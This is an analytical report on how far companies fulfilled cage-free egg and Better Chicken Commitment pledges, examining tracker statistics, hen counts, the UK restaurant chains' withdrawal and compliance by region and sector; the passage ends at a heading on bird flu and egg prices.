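
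The rate also shows little about whether companies met their deadlines. A company that promised cage-free eggs by 2018 and finished in 2024 counts the same as one that finished early. The date of the count matters too. The Alliance usually takes its figures in April, but in 2025 it waited until July, which gave companies three more months. In the comments on Betts's *As of July 2025, 92% of cage-free egg commitments*, a reader suggested counting only the pledges fulfilled by the end of their deadline year, which would give a true on-time rate. Betts, the Alliance's director, replied that the Alliance had delayed the count because of its workload and that an April count would also have shown an improvement on the previous year. The reply answers the suspicion that the Alliance chose a favorable date, but it does not give the on-time rate.

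In its 2026 petition *Tell Corporate Execs*, The Humane League accuses six companies, including Unilever, Aldi Süd and Wyndham Hotels, of abandoning their commitments. It says that some removed deadlines from their websites and others stopped disclosing their progress. If a tracker drops pledges that companies withdraw or postpone, the fulfilment rate rises even though companies have fulfilled no more pledges. For example, if 1,000 pledges fall due and companies fulfil 300, the rate is 30%, but dropping 100 withdrawn or postponed pledges raises it to 33%. To avoid this, a tracker has to keep every pledge under its original date.

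The most serious limitation is that every company counts the same. McDonald's, which was buying two billion eggs a year in the US when it pledged, counts as one fulfilled pledge, and so does the Indonesian company Monolog Coffee. Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare* reports that Kroger, one of the largest American grocers, missed its 2025 deadline. Kroger's and Walmart's failures count as two pledges out of more than 2,000, although supermarkets sell over half of all eggs in the US. The blog post *Cage-free in the US* found that nearly all the big American grocers had promised to be cage-free by 2025, and that the results ranged from a couple at practically 100% to some that report nothing.

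Another commenter told Betts that the 92% would overstate progress if companies that buy more eggs had fulfilled fewer of their pledges, and asked whether the Alliance had considered weighting by hens or eggs. Weighting would be difficult because few companies publish how many eggs they buy, but pledges vary widely in size. In 2017, United Egg Producers estimated 224 million hens for 219 companies, or about a million per pledge. The 85 global companies that reported progress in 2024 affected an estimated 3.3 million hens, or about 39,000 each.

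Counting every pledge equally can also understate what companies have done, because a partly met pledge counts as unmet. About 91% of Marriott's egg spending at the US hotels it manages went to cage-free eggs, and Unilever reports 100% cage-free eggs in Europe and North America, but neither has met its worldwide pledge. Even Walmart, at 30%, sells many cage-free eggs. Counting hens instead of pledges shows how these errors balance out.

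### Pledges and hens

The US is the best place to make this comparison because the Department of Agriculture publishes figures on the national flock. In 2014, about 17 million hens, or 6% of the flock, were cage-free. Open Philanthropy put the 2019 figure at 67 million, or 20%. The share reached 45.7% in 2025 and, according to BriefGlance, 48% by May 2026. It rose by about three percentage points a year from 2014 to 2019 and by more than four a year from 2019 to 2025.

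Faunalytics estimates that 75% of the American flock must be cage-free to meet the pledges. That is consistent with United Egg Producers' figure of 224 million hens, which is 67% of the 2019 flock or 79% of the 2014 flock. Getting from 6% to 75% meant moving another 69% of the flock out of cages. The industry had moved 40% by 2025 and 42% by May 2026, about three-fifths of what was needed. In a flock of 300 million, about 80 million more hens would have to be moved.

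The shortfall was already visible in 2019. Egg producers planned to add or convert cage-free housing for 12 million hens that year, but reaching 224 million by 2025 would have required well over 20 million a year. They were still planning new cages for a million hens.

The share of American hens that are cage-free limits how far companies can have kept their American pledges, whatever the companies report. Meeting the pledges would require an estimated 75% of hens to be cage-free, and 48% are. Even if every cage-free egg in the country went to a company that had pledged to buy them, those companies would have received at most 64% of the eggs they promised to buy. (The worldwide share of pledges fulfilled is also 64%, but this is a coincidence.) The true figure must be lower, since some cage-free eggs go to buyers that never made a pledge. The limit depends on the 75% estimate, which in turn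 depends on how one interprets the vaguer pledges.

So American companies had done better by volume than the 2025 cohort's pledge rate suggests, but much worse than 92%. The pledges did not cause all of the rise, however. Eleven states have passed laws against producing or selling eggs from caged hens, so a supermarket in one of those states may have to sell cage-free eggs even if it never pledged to.

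Other evidence suggests that producers have moved away from cages for good. An Open Philanthropy staff member asked makers of hen housing about their sales at the world's largest poultry trade show, in Atlanta. Almost all said they had stopped selling new cages in North America and Europe. These firms have no pledges of their own to defend, but conversations at a trade show are weaker evidence than an audit. If the firms are right, the share of hens in cages will keep falling as old barns wear out, though barns can last for decades.

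### Do more pledges mean fewer caged hens?

Even an accurate count of kept pledges would not show how many hens left cages because of them. Mendez and Peacock, of The Humane League's research arm, tried to estimate this in *The Impact of Corporate Social Responsibility on Animal Welfare Standards*, using data on 44 countries over 13 years. Faunalytics reports that they found each additional pledge was associated with a 0.035 percentage point increase in the share of hens kept cage-free.

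Each pledge is associated with only a small rise, but there are many pledges. At that rate, 100 pledges would go with a rise of 3.5 percentage points. One pledge would correspond to about 105,000 birds in a country with 300 million hens, and to 3,500 in a country with 10 million. If the pledges had been only publicity, one would expect no relationship after accounting for other influences.

Those influences are hard to account for. Companies may be more willing to make pledges in countries where shoppers already buy cage-free eggs, where farmers already produce them or where a ban on cages is on the way. The share of cage-free hens would then have risen in those countries anyway, and the estimate would overstate the pledges' effect. The estimate could also be too low, because barns are slow to build and many buyers delayed, so some of a pledge's effect arrives long after the announcement.

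An average across 44 countries may also not describe any single country well. US companies made more than 300 pledges between 2015 and 2017. At 0.035 points each, those would correspond to a rise of about 11 points, but the actual rise from 2014 to 2025 was about 40. Perhaps American pledges were unusually large, because a few grocers and restaurant chains buy so many of the country's eggs, or perhaps state laws caused much of the increase. The average can't distinguish between these explanations, because it counts a pledge from Walmart the same as one from a chain of cafés.

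## Broiler pledges and why so few were met

Companies have a much worse record on chicken meat than on eggs. Faunalytics reports that, as of February 2026, they had fulfilled 6% of the Better Chicken Commitment (BCC) pledges due in 2025 or earlier, compared with 64% of cage-free pledges. A cage-free pledge requires one change to a hen's housing, but a company must meet all of the BCC's rules on space, surroundings, breed and slaughter before its pledge counts as fulfilled.

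### What the BCC requires

The table sets the UK version of the Better Chicken Commitment beside the US one.

| Requirement | UK | US |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Space | At most 30 kg of chicken per square metre | At most 6 lb per square foot (about 29 kg per square metre) |
| Surroundings | Light of at least 50 lux, including natural light; two metres of perch and two pecking materials per 1,000 birds; limits on air pollution | Three inches of loose litter; eight hours of light at 50 lux and six of darkness; one perch, platform, straw bale or similar object per 1,000 birds or 1,000 square feet |
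| Breed | A listed breed, or one that passes a welfare test by the RSPCA, a British animal charity | A listed breed, or one that passes the RSPCA's test or a similar American one |
| Slaughter | Gas stunning, or electrical stunning without turning live birds upside down | Gas stunning in several steps, with no handling beforehand |
| Proof | Third-party audits and yearly public progress reports | The same |

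Both versions ban cages. The UK text covers fresh, frozen and processed chicken, so a supermarket cannot meet it by changing only its fresh chicken. The space rule allows about 11 birds of 2.8 kg per square metre, compared with 15 (42 kg) in Europe's most crowded conventional barns. The breed rule excludes the fast-growing breeds that supply most of the world's chicken.

The Better Chicken Commitment's *Auditing Guidelines* for the US require a yearly audit by an independent firm, which must visit every farm and slaughterhouse at least once every three years. The campaign groups do not conduct audits.

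In the UK, companies had until 2026 to meet all the requirements, though those that signed after 2023 could agree a later date with a campaign group. An earlier US version, in Compassion in World Farming's *The Better Chicken Commitment*, set a 2024 deadline for everything except the breed requirement, which was due by 2026. The current US version lets each company set its own dates, and according to its text, signatories have given themselves three to seven years.

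### The record so far

Companies met 35% of the pledges due by 2025 in Europe and 1% in North America. The worldwide rate was 6%, so only about one in seven of the pledges can have been European, assuming that few came from other regions. The worldwide rate therefore mostly reflects North American companies. The European rate covers only companies with early deadlines, and it may fall once trackers add the pledges due in 2026, as the cage-free rate did when the 2025 pledges came due. More than 350 BCC pledges worldwide have a 2026 deadline.

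Faunalytics also found that 76% of the companies with pledges due by 2025 had not publicly reported any progress. Some may have made progress without reporting it, but a company paying extra for higher-welfare chicken would normally want its customers to know.

American companies were slow to report from the start. Faunalytics' *Corporations Report On Chicken Welfare Improvements* found that only 12 of 220 had published their progress by January 2022. Most of the 12 said that at least 90% of their chickens already met the rules on space and surroundings, but none reported any progress on breed. Whole Foods Market's *Statement on Broiler Chicken Welfare* reports 100% compliance on space, litter, lighting and enrichment (objects such as perches and bales) and 86% on gas stunning in 2025, but its table has no row for breed. Perdue, a large American chicken producer, offers customers chicken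 that meets "all 2024 animal welfare criteria" in the BCC. Under the earlier US text, those criteria include everything except the breed rule.

The European record is more detailed because Compassion in World Farming publishes a yearly review called ChickenTrack. The 2025 edition came out in March 2026 and assessed 107 of the more than 410 European signatories, chosen for their influence. According to Ethical Marketing News' *ChickenTrack 2025 Shows Steady Progress on Broiler Welfare*, 76 of the 107 reported on their progress and three had met every requirement. These were the retailers Waitrose in Britain and REMA 1000 in Norway, and the Norwegian producer Norsk Kylling, which did so in 2022. Waitrose went from 14% to 100% compliance on the breed requirement in a single year.

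Ten companies had fully met the requirement for natural light, nine for enrichment, and eight each for gas stunning and space. Nine had switched at least half of their chicken to approved breeds, up from three the year before. Another 36 had switched less than 10%, and 17 of those, including Burger King, Papa Johns and the caterer Compass Group, had switched none.

Breed cannot be the only obstacle, though campaigners and companies both describe it as the main one. Only eight of the 107 companies had fully met the space rule, so at most eight would have complied even if the BCC had no breed rule.

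A few more companies may meet their pledges by the end of 2026. Compassion's food director wrote in Poultry News in July 2025 that Marks & Spencer was on track to do so for all its chicken. But most of the companies in ChickenTrack had too much left to do to finish in the nine months after the March report, and Compassion has offered them extensions. Newer signatories chose later dates, such as 2030 for the pet-food maker Hill's and 2032 for Domino's in the UK and Ireland. McDonald's, whose egg pledge set the date for many others, has not signed the BCC in any European country, according to Poultry World's *Europe*.

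### Why breed is the sticking point

A slower-growing chicken eats more over its life and spends longer in the barn. Faunalytics' *The Impact Of The European Chicken Commitment* summarises a study by Wageningen University & Research in the Netherlands, which compared the Ross 308, a standard fast-growing bird, with the Hubbard Redbro, which the BCC allows. The Ross reaches 2.8 kg in 42 days and the Redbro in 47 to 49. For each kilogram of growth, the Ross eats 1.55 kg of feed and the Redbro 1.77 kg, or 14% more. Growing the Redbro's feed therefore also takes 14% more land.

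Wageningen researchers found that the full BCC standard raised farm costs by an average of 18.5% across six European countries, including the cost of giving the birds more space. Poultry News reported that a study by the consultancy ADAS for AVEC, the European poultry industry's trade body, put the increase at 37.5% per kilogram of meat. AVEC argued that earlier studies had understated the cost because they priced live birds, and slower-growing birds yield less meat. That cannot explain the whole difference, since the Wageningen researchers also calculated the cost through processing and found an increase of only 19%.

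Cost does not fully explain why companies did so much worse on broilers than on eggs. Faunalytics estimates that chicken meeting the Better Chicken Commitment (BCC) costs 6% to 22% more worldwide, while American egg producers put the extra cost of cage-free eggs at 8% to 19% or more. The two ranges are similar, though the BCC's is less certain because so few farms have adopted the whole standard.

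A bigger difference may be that companies buy chickens in pieces. If a restaurant chain sells only wings and breast fillets, other buyers have to pay the higher price for the rest of each bird, or the chain has to cover the extra cost of the whole chicken. Ruth Edge, KFC's head of sustainability in the UK, gave this as a main reason for the company's delay. She told the trade magazine Poultry Business that KFC buys cuts and could hardly get any slower-growing chicken while most retailers still sold the conventional kind. The retailers could point out that the big restaurant chains had not switched either.

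### KFC and the Sustainable Chicken Forum

Edge made those remarks in 2024, when she said KFC still hoped to meet the BCC but not by its deadline. Poultry News reported that KFC drew criticism in early 2025 for admitting it would miss the 2026 deadline. KFC planned to give its British and Irish chickens more space by then but keep using conventional breeds. ChickenTrack later put KFC UK & Ireland's compliance with the breed requirement at 0.7%.

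In February 2026, KFC and seven other restaurant businesses withdrew from the BCC together. They owned or franchised 18 brands in Britain, including Burger King, Nando's, Wagamama and Pizza Hut. The trade body UKHospitality's announcement, *Hospitality industry launches sustainable chicken forum to drive welfare and sustainability progress*, says the companies had made significant progress but could no longer support a framework that required only slower-growing breeds. Their new group, the Sustainable Chicken Forum, would balance welfare against emissions and supply. Citing the ADAS study, they argued that slower-growing breeds produce 24.4% more greenhouse gas and that switching to them could cut European poultry production by as much as 44%. They added that local planners often reject the larger farms that would replace the lost production.

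The 44% figure is plausible if nobody builds new barns, but the slower-growing breed accounts for little of it. In the Wageningen study's Dutch example, a conventional farm houses 90,000 birds at a time and raises 7.45 flocks a year, or about 670,000 birds. Under the BCC, the same farm houses 51,300 birds and raises 6.76 flocks, or about 347,000 birds. It can raise about 414,000 if the farmer sends part of each flock to slaughter early, which the BCC discourages. That is 38% to 48% fewer birds than the conventional farm raises. Slower growth reduces the number of flocks by only 9% to 13%, so most of the loss comes from putting fewer birds in the barn, which KFC had said it would do anyway.

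The Humane League UK's *Sustaining Suffering*, a reply to the companies, puts the increase in emissions at 11%. The Wageningen study supports the lower figure, finding increases of 6% at the farm and 11% after processing. The reply also points out that seven of the eight businesses had announced expansion plans in the past year, and that selling more chicken raises emissions too. It estimates that dropping fast-growing breeds would cost the average British shopper 46 pence a week.

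Campaigners also overstated some of their claims. Compassion told Poultry News it was "unfounded" to say the breeds are worse for the environment, but in the Wageningen study they needed more land and caused more emissions per kilogram. The Humane League UK estimated that the eight businesses' decision would affect 479 million birds a year. That is more than half of the 794 million that Compassion attributes to all 107 companies in ChickenTrack, so the two groups probably count birds differently.

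The companies' environmental argument has some force, but it does not explain the timing, because slower-growing chickens already needed more feed when the companies signed. They had since learned that the supply had not appeared and that most of their competitors were not paying for it. By leaving together, they also made it harder for campaigners to single out one brand. Forum members promise to keep improving welfare, but their announcement contains no targets or dates that could be used to show they have fallen short.

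### The Dutch supermarkets

Dutch supermarkets did change breeds, at least for fresh chicken. The campaign group Wakker Dier spent almost a decade attacking them for selling fast-growing birds, known in Dutch as *plofkip*. The supermarkets changed in two steps, in 2016 and 2023, according to the Wageningen paper *Welfare, environmental impact and economy of broiler chicken production*. In the first, chains such as Albert Heijn and Jumbo introduced their own slower-growing chickens, which lived about a week longer. DutchNews.nl (2018) reported that the share of birds with foot sores had fallen from 50% in 2011 to between 15% and 20%.

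In the second step, the supermarkets promised that by the end of 2023 all their fresh chicken would have at least one star from Beter Leven ("better life"), a label run by the Dutch Society for the Protection of Animals. One-star chickens grow more slowly and have daylight, more space and a covered outdoor area. WUR's *Economics of broiler production systems in the Netherlands* found that they cost 44% more to raise than conventional birds, while first-step chickens cost 20% more. So Dutch retailers accepted a standard that was probably more expensive to meet than the BCC.

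Faunalytics is only partly right when it credits the entire Dutch chicken industry with meeting the Beter Leven standard and gives cooperation along the whole supply chain as the likely reason. The industry did propose a joint plan, the Chicken of Tomorrow, which would have removed regular chicken from supermarkets. It shelved the plan after the Dutch competition authority, ACM, objected in *Industry-wide arrangements for the so-called Chicken of Tomorrow restrict competition*. ACM's *Dutch supermarkets offer chicken meat that is more sustainable* later concluded that the supermarkets had been able to switch "of their own accord". ACM had a reason to say so, having opposed the joint plan, but the supermarkets did switch without it.

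The Dutch supermarkets seem to have committed to higher-welfare chicken one after another. Albert Heijn, the market leader, adopted the one-star label and the other chains followed, according to DutchNews.nl's *Supermarkets to sell 'better life' chicken only from end 2023* (2021). NL Times' *No more factory farm chickens in Dutch supermarkets by end 2023* (2021) reported that the last was Boni, whose director said it had been waiting for suppliers to confirm that they could deliver. Suppliers had to cooperate, and Resource's *Ban on cut-price chicken may lead to successful food transition* (2021) describes farmers negotiating prices with supermarkets and slaughterhouses. But each chain made its own decision, knowing that its rivals faced the same campaign and would soon have the same costs.

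Much of the Dutch industry did not change. Ingredients Network's *Dutch supermarkets will sell only free-range chicken in 2023* (2021) notes that frozen chicken and products such as soup could still contain fast-growing birds (the headline is wrong, since one-star chickens are not free-range). In 2018, Wakker Dier said that the Netherlands exported 70% of its chickens, most of them fast-growing. The supermarkets' narrower promise was easier to keep than the BCC, which would have required them to find slower-growing meat for every soup and ready meal as well as for fresh chicken.

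### One requirement or several

The Dutch case shows that companies can meet a standard with several parts, including a change of breed. But when a pledge has several parts, a company can meet the easier ones and put off the hardest. Archer-Zeff and Chappell-Bates (2026), in *THL UK's reflections on the Sustainable Chicken Forum*, compared British chicken farming in 2017, when The Humane League UK began work, with 2026:

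| | 2017 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Space | 38 kg per square metre for about 95% of production | 30 kg per square metre for about 80% |
| Natural light and enrichment | Absent for the vast majority of birds | Present for about 95% |
| Slower-growing breeds | 4–5% | About 10% |

The figures come from campaigners and partly from industry contacts, and UKHospitality puts slower-growing breeds at only 5%. Even so, hundreds of millions of British chickens a year now have more room and some daylight, although hardly any company has fulfilled its BCC pledge. Many of the companies that made these changes never signed a pledge, and most big British supermarkets have not joined the BCC. Sainsbury's adopted the 30 kg limit for its chickens in March 2023, and seven other supermarkets followed. In the Netherlands, too, competitors copied one large retailer.

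A pledge with one requirement has fewer ways to fail, and its result is easier for outsiders to understand. Archer-Zeff and Chappell-Bates, who work for The Humane League UK, report that many companies had never reviewed their chicken supply, and that some did not really know where their chicken came from. Those companies had to collect figures on six criteria. Archer-Zeff and Chappell-Bates concede that their organization relied too heavily on its cage-free campaigns as a template and should have begun checking companies' progress much earlier.

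The two kinds of pledge also differ in public awareness, not only in the number of requirements. British groups had campaigned against cages since the 1960s, and since 2004 EU law has required egg boxes to show how the hens lived. Chicken has no equivalent label. In the group's January 2026 survey, only 37% of British respondents said they were aware of the problem of fast-growing chickens, and the group thinks even that is too high. A campaigner quoted in *KFC, Nando's, Wagamama and Burger King drop pledge to improve* says a call to let chickens out of cages resonates far more with the public than one for slower-growing breeds. A pledge on breed alone might therefore have failed too.

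As with eggs, counting only fully met pledges hides partial progress. But giving equal credit for each part would also mislead, because Compassion argues that fast-growing birds cannot fully benefit from space and light while their growth is making them ill. Tracking each requirement separately, as ChickenTrack does, avoids both problems. The earlier American text partly did this by giving breed its own deadline, but that also let a producer like Perdue advertise that it met all the 2024 criteria without mentioning the breed requirement due in 2026.

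## Which companies complied, by sector and region

Companies in some regions and sectors were much more likely than others to meet their cage-free pledges. Faunalytics reports that, as of February 2026, companies had met 70% of the pledges due by 2025 in Europe and between 38% and 62% in each of the other regions. The table lists these rates alongside the number of companies with pledges for any deadline. *Global Cage-Free Markets* (Caputo and Sun, 2026), a study of hotels' egg buying for the World Sustainable Hospitality Alliance, an industry body, is the source for the company counts.

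| Region | Companies with pledges | Share of pledges due by 2025 that companies had met |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Europe | 1,458 | 70% |
| Africa | 178 | 62% |
| Asia | 376 | 58% |
| Latin America | 600 | 50% |
| North America | 611 | between 38% and 62% |
| Oceania | 178 | between 38% and 62% |

The lowest rate, 38%, must be North America's or Oceania's, and neither region's rate can be higher than Africa's. The regional counts total 3,401, but only 2,816 companies had pledged, so many companies are counted in more than one region. A multinational that misses a worldwide pledge may therefore lower the rate in several regions.

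### What lies behind the regional rates

European companies had the easiest task because the EU banned battery cages in 2012. The ban still allowed enriched cages, but Caputo and Sun credit regulation with creating a large and steady supply of cage-free eggs. They put the cage-free share of egg production at 95% in Germany and 92% in the Netherlands, compared with about 10% in China and 5% to 10% in India, Indonesia, Brazil and Mexico. Hotels told them that cage-free eggs cost about 10% more than caged ones in Europe, 20% to 35% more in the US, and 80% to 300% more in developing markets.

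Cage-free supply does not always depend on law. Nearly 60% of Colombia's hens are cage-free, which Faunalytics attributes largely to low costs. In Canada, egg farmers mostly replaced battery cages with enriched cages, and only 18% of hens are cage-free. Canada's low share probably holds down the North American compliance rate, since a company with a pledge for the whole continent needs cage-free eggs in Canada too.

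Market concentration also matters. Campaigners can change much of a country's egg buying if a few supermarkets dominate it, but in India street vendors sell many of the eggs, so no single company is worth a big campaign. Concentration among producers can have the opposite effect. A campaigner told Faunalytics that Latin America's largest egg producer has strong ties to policymakers, which could make change harder.

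North America has more than three times as many pledges as Africa, but its compliance rate is no higher. The larger number should have helped too, because farmers can build cage-free barns with more confidence if they have many possible buyers.

Africa's 62% is hard to reconcile with other evidence. Caputo and Sun describe the continent as being at a "pre-transition stage", with almost no commercial cage-free production, and hotel groups there have hardly begun to switch. About 39% of African eggs come from hens outside cages, but most of these eggs come from smallholders and backyards, which could supply a local restaurant more easily than an international hotel chain. The rate also depends on few companies. If 100 African pledges had fallen due, four companies would account for the whole difference between Africa and Asia.

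Asia's 58% can also mislead because few of the region's eggs appear to be cage-free. A Humane League employee, commenting on *Cage-free in the US*, estimated the share at 2% or 3% at most, and Caputo and Sun put China's at only 10%. Companies could meet most of the Asian pledges with so few eggs only if most of those companies were small buyers, or if some relied on credits.

### Caterers, manufacturers and restaurants in the US

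The Humane League planned three reports for 2026 on American food-service companies, manufacturers and restaurants (*The 2026 Eggsposé*, 2026). Fergus (2026), in *2026 Eggsposé*, summarises the food-service report, which covers the firms that run canteens in hospitals, universities and offices. Five had finished switching to cage-free eggs: HHS Culinary & Nutrition Solutions in 2017, Creative Dining in 2019, Whitsons and Quest Food Management in 2020, and Thompson Hospitality in 2021. AVI Foodsystems, Guest Services, Genuine Foods and Southern Foodservice had deleted their policies. OPAA! kept a partial policy but reported no progress.

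Fergus argues that these companies have less excuse than anyone, because long contracts with institutions let them forecast how many meals they will serve. They can therefore promise an egg supplier steady orders. This explains well how the five kept their pledges, but not why they did, since the companies that deleted their policies presumably had similar contracts.

Manufacturers did better. The Humane League's *Did These Companies Keep Their Promises?* (2026) concludes that most followed through. Ohlemeier's *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (2026) gives examples from both ends of the ratings. Danone fulfilled its pledge in 2020, Hain Celestial in 2021, Hershey in 2022 and Campbell's in 2025. Land O'Lakes, HP Hood and Flowers Foods removed their policies. Ruiz Foods missed its 2025 deadline and does not report its progress. The group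 picked these eight companies as examples, so the even split does not show that half the sector failed.

Manufacturers can also use fewer eggs. The Humane League's *Here Are the Food Manufacturers That Kept Their Word to Animals* (2026) notes that substitutes can now bind snack bars and emulsify dressings, and that Conagra and PepsiCo have cited reformulation as part of their plans. The article lists PepsiCo among the companies whose eggs are all cage-free, but this presumably applies only to the US, because the article also reports that PepsiCo still expects to meet part of its global commitment through reformulation.

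Restaurant results are more mixed. McDonald's and Starbucks had finished going cage-free by mid-2025, according to Bollard and Buckland. That year The Humane League criticised Subway, Wendy's, Bojangles, Bob Evans and Chick-fil-A for failing to report progress or commit to removing cages. Wendy's had set a 2020 deadline. Chick-fil-A had until 2026, but the company called that date "uncertain" on its website and blamed bird flu and other industry conditions, according to Tasting Table's *Chick-Fil-A Is Breaking Its Promise*.

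Compliance can differ even between chains with the same owner. Inspire Brands, which owns Arby's and Dunkin', reported that Arby's met its pledge in 2020, though it noted in a footnote that shortages had limited supply. According to Inspire's 2022 report, as cited by Media OutReach Newswire, about 30% of the eggs on Dunkin's U.S. breakfast sandwiches were cage-free. Dunkin' presumably needs far more eggs than Arby's, which is best known for roast beef sandwiches, so it had more to change.

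### Why grocers are the hardest case

Grocers matter more than any of these sectors because they sell over half of American eggs. Only about 12% go to food service, and manufacturers and exporters take the rest. Yet retailers are just 123 of the 534 US companies with pledges in Caputo and Sun's count, so a table of pledges understates their importance. Josh Balk runs the Accountability Board, which presses food companies to keep their animal welfare policies. In Vox's *The real reason all of your eggs still aren’t cage-free* (2026), he estimates that grocers are to blame for most of the gap between the 48% of hens that are now cage-free and a possible 80%.

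The table compares the deadlines listed in Fortune's *This is the latest giant company to free its chickens* (2016) with the situation Vox described ten years later.

| Grocer | Deadline, as listed in 2016 | Position in March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Costco | None in the US | Mostly fulfilled |
| BJ's Wholesale | 2022 | Mostly fulfilled |
| Trader Joe's | 2025 | Mostly fulfilled |
| Target | 2025 | Moderate progress |
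| Kroger | 2025 | Far behind |
| Albertsons | 2025 | No public figures |
| Aldi | 2025 | No public figures |

Vox also listed Walmart and Publix as far behind, and Wegmans and H-E-B as publishing nothing. Many of the leaders and laggards were the same in 2019, when Open Philanthropy reported that 89% of Costco's egg sales were cage-free, up from 26% in 2015. The four biggest grocers, including Walmart, were then at 12% to 29%. Walmart has since reached only 30%.

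Switching to cage-free eggs is difficult for grocers because their customers can compare the prices of caged and cage-free eggs. According to Vox, cage-free eggs cost about 19 cents more per dozen to produce, or 1.6 cents an egg. That is about 6% of the price of a $3 carton, and a cheaper carton may be on the same shelf. For a $5 breakfast sandwich with one egg, the extra cost is 0.3% of the price, and the customer has no caged version to compare it with.

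Many shoppers choose cheaper eggs. Caputo and Sun cite a survey in which half of American consumers would pay no more than 30 cents extra for a dozen cage-free eggs. They also cite a 2018 study by Lusk that found 13% to 20% of consumers would stop buying eggs if conventional eggs were no longer sold. A single grocer that dropped caged eggs could lose a larger share of its customers, because they could buy caged eggs from a rival and might do the rest of their shopping there.

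In a survey of one large chain's customers, 46% said they would definitely or probably shop elsewhere if the store broke its cage-free pledge. But in another survey that Faunalytics cites, 56% of egg buyers did not know whether their grocery store had made one. Hardly anyone may notice if a grocer misses its deadline, whereas the grocer can see within a week the sales it loses over price.

Grocers have some control over the price gap between caged and cage-free eggs. The Humane League argues that they sell caged eggs cheaply to attract customers and add an unnecessary markup to cage-free ones. This may be true of some stores. But Faunalytics puts the average premium for American shoppers at 21 to 23 cents a dozen, which is hardly more than the extra cost of production, so cutting the markup would not close the gap.

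The grocers that succeeded may have found it easier to limit customers' choice of eggs. Costco and BJ's are warehouse clubs, which stock relatively few versions of each product. Sam's Club, the third big American warehouse club, has made moderate progress even though its owner, Walmart, is far behind. Three chains are a small sample, but the pattern makes sense because shoppers who find only one or two kinds of egg have less to compare.

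By mid-2025, seven of the ten largest British supermarket chains and almost all the major German ones had stopped selling caged eggs, Bollard and Buckland reported. This left British shoppers with fewer places to buy cheaper caged eggs. But six months before the deadline, Compassion in Food Business warned in *Ten years on, UK retailers face scrutiny from animal welfare groups* that several British chains were not on track.

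### Worldwide pledges kept in richer markets

Multinationals often met their worldwide pledges in Europe or North America but not elsewhere. Animal advocates compared ten companies, and Media OutReach Newswire published the comparison in November 2026. The table gives the six most informative results.

| Company | North America or Europe | Asia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IHG | 99.2% of US hotels, 79.9% of European ones | 8.9% of hotels in East Asia and the Pacific, 0% in Greater China |
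| Marriott | 90.8% of egg spending at managed US hotels | 59.1% at managed hotels in Greater China |
| Unilever | 100% of eggs | 7% in Asia and Oceania (2023) |
| Aramark | 77% of eggs in the US, 83% in Europe | No figure |
| Grupo Bimbo | 46% in North America | 57% in Europe, Asia and Africa combined |
| Inspire Brands | About 30% at Dunkin' in the US (2022) | No figure |

The other four were Kraft Heinz, Mondelēz, Radisson and Sodexo. Several of the ten have changed their pledges to fit these results. Unilever is ending its worldwide commitment, Kraft Heinz has narrowed its pledge, and Sodexo has postponed its deadline in some countries. Radisson will not set further public dates "where credible pathways are not yet clear". Bimbo, the Mexican bakery company, doubts the "operational feasibility" of its original timeline and has not named a new one. It is also an exception to the pattern,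 because its North American figure is the lower of the two.

Companies may have little to gain from completing the switch to cage-free eggs in Asia. Aramark buys less than 15% of its eggs in Asia and Latin America combined, and both Unilever and Kraft Heinz describe North America and Europe as their "biggest markets". Such a company can be mostly cage-free without switching in the countries where cage-free eggs are hardest to find and carry the highest price premium.

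The hotels that Caputo and Sun interviewed said that even where cage-free farms exist in Asia, many cannot deliver the quantity, quality or paperwork that a large chain needs. Campaigners told Caputo and Sun that most of the region's major cities now have several producers able to serve hotels, and that Indonesia has gone from a few cage-free farms to about 20. Both accounts can be true, because a farm that could supply one hotel in Jakarta may be unable to supply a resort on a distant island. Mercy For Animals' *Sustainability Requires More Than Commitments* responds to the industry by arguing that companies should be helping to build the supply chains their promises require.

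Other hotel groups have done much better in parts of the same region. Hilton reports that its managed hotels buy only cage-free eggs in the Philippines and more than 95% cage-free in Malaysia and Thailand. At the end of 2025, 91% of Accor's hotels in South Korea offered only cage-free eggs, as did 88% in the Philippines and 80% in Thailand. These results make it difficult for IHG to blame supply alone for its 8.9% in East Asia and the Pacific.

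The Hilton and Accor figures are weaker evidence about China, which is not among the countries the advocates cited. The advocates also had reason to pick each company's best countries, because they wanted to show that the transition was possible. Marriott's 59% is more useful, since it shows that a hotel group can buy substantial amounts of cage-free egg in Greater China. IHG's 0% does not necessarily mean that its Chinese hotels buy none, because IHG mainly counts hotels whose brand has a cage-free standard in that country.

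### Which traits predict compliance

Control over purchasing is one of the better predictors of whether a company kept its pledge. In the US, Britain, Australia and several other markets, Caputo and Sun found that franchised hotels had cage-free rates 20 to 50 percentage points below those of managed hotels in the same region. Both groups face roughly the same egg supply and laws, so these probably don't explain much of the gap. Head office can remove caged eggs from the catalogue for a hotel it manages, but often can only recommend a supplier to a franchisee. Price may still explain some of the difference, since franchised hotels are often cheaper and include breakfast in the room rate.

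In Europe the two kinds of hotel had similar rates, with franchised hotels above 90%. Rates were also similar in China, the Middle East and Africa, where cage-free eggs are scarce. Control seems to matter most where a hotel can get cage-free eggs but can still choose cheaper eggs from caged hens.

Company size is a poor predictor of whether a pledge was kept. McDonald's and Walmart are both very large but had different outcomes, and small caterers appear both among the companies that finished and among those that deleted their policies. A firm deadline was not necessary either, since Costco succeeded without one. What a company sells and where it buys its eggs appear to matter more, though nobody has tested these traits together on a full list of pledges.

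Several of the sector comparisons rest on very few companies. Five of the ten food-service firms that Fergus named had finished. Adding Aramark and Compass Group, whose US businesses had not, lowers the share from 50% to 42%. Those two probably buy far more eggs than most of the others.

Reporting can also distort the results, because a company that has met its pledge has more reason to publish its figures than one that has barely started. New Food Magazine reported that 71% of the large companies in the 2026 animal welfare benchmark that have eggs in their supply chains disclosed some progress, up from 67% in 2024. The rise could mean that more companies made progress, or only that more disclosed it. Companies can also stop disclosing. In 2025 Open Philanthropy described Albertsons as sharing its progress after quietly removing its 100% pledge, but by March 2026 Vox listed it among the grocers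 with no public figures, which leaves it unclear whether its cage-free egg sales had risen or fallen.

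## Bird flu and egg prices as reasons for missing the deadline

Aramark and Chick-fil-A are among the companies that blame bird flu for their slow progress on cage-free eggs. The timing makes their explanation plausible. The virus reached American poultry farms in February 2022, and the average price of a dozen eggs hit a record $6.23 in March 2025, nine months before most of the pledges were due. But some companies were already years behind when the outbreak began.

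### How an outbreak raises prices

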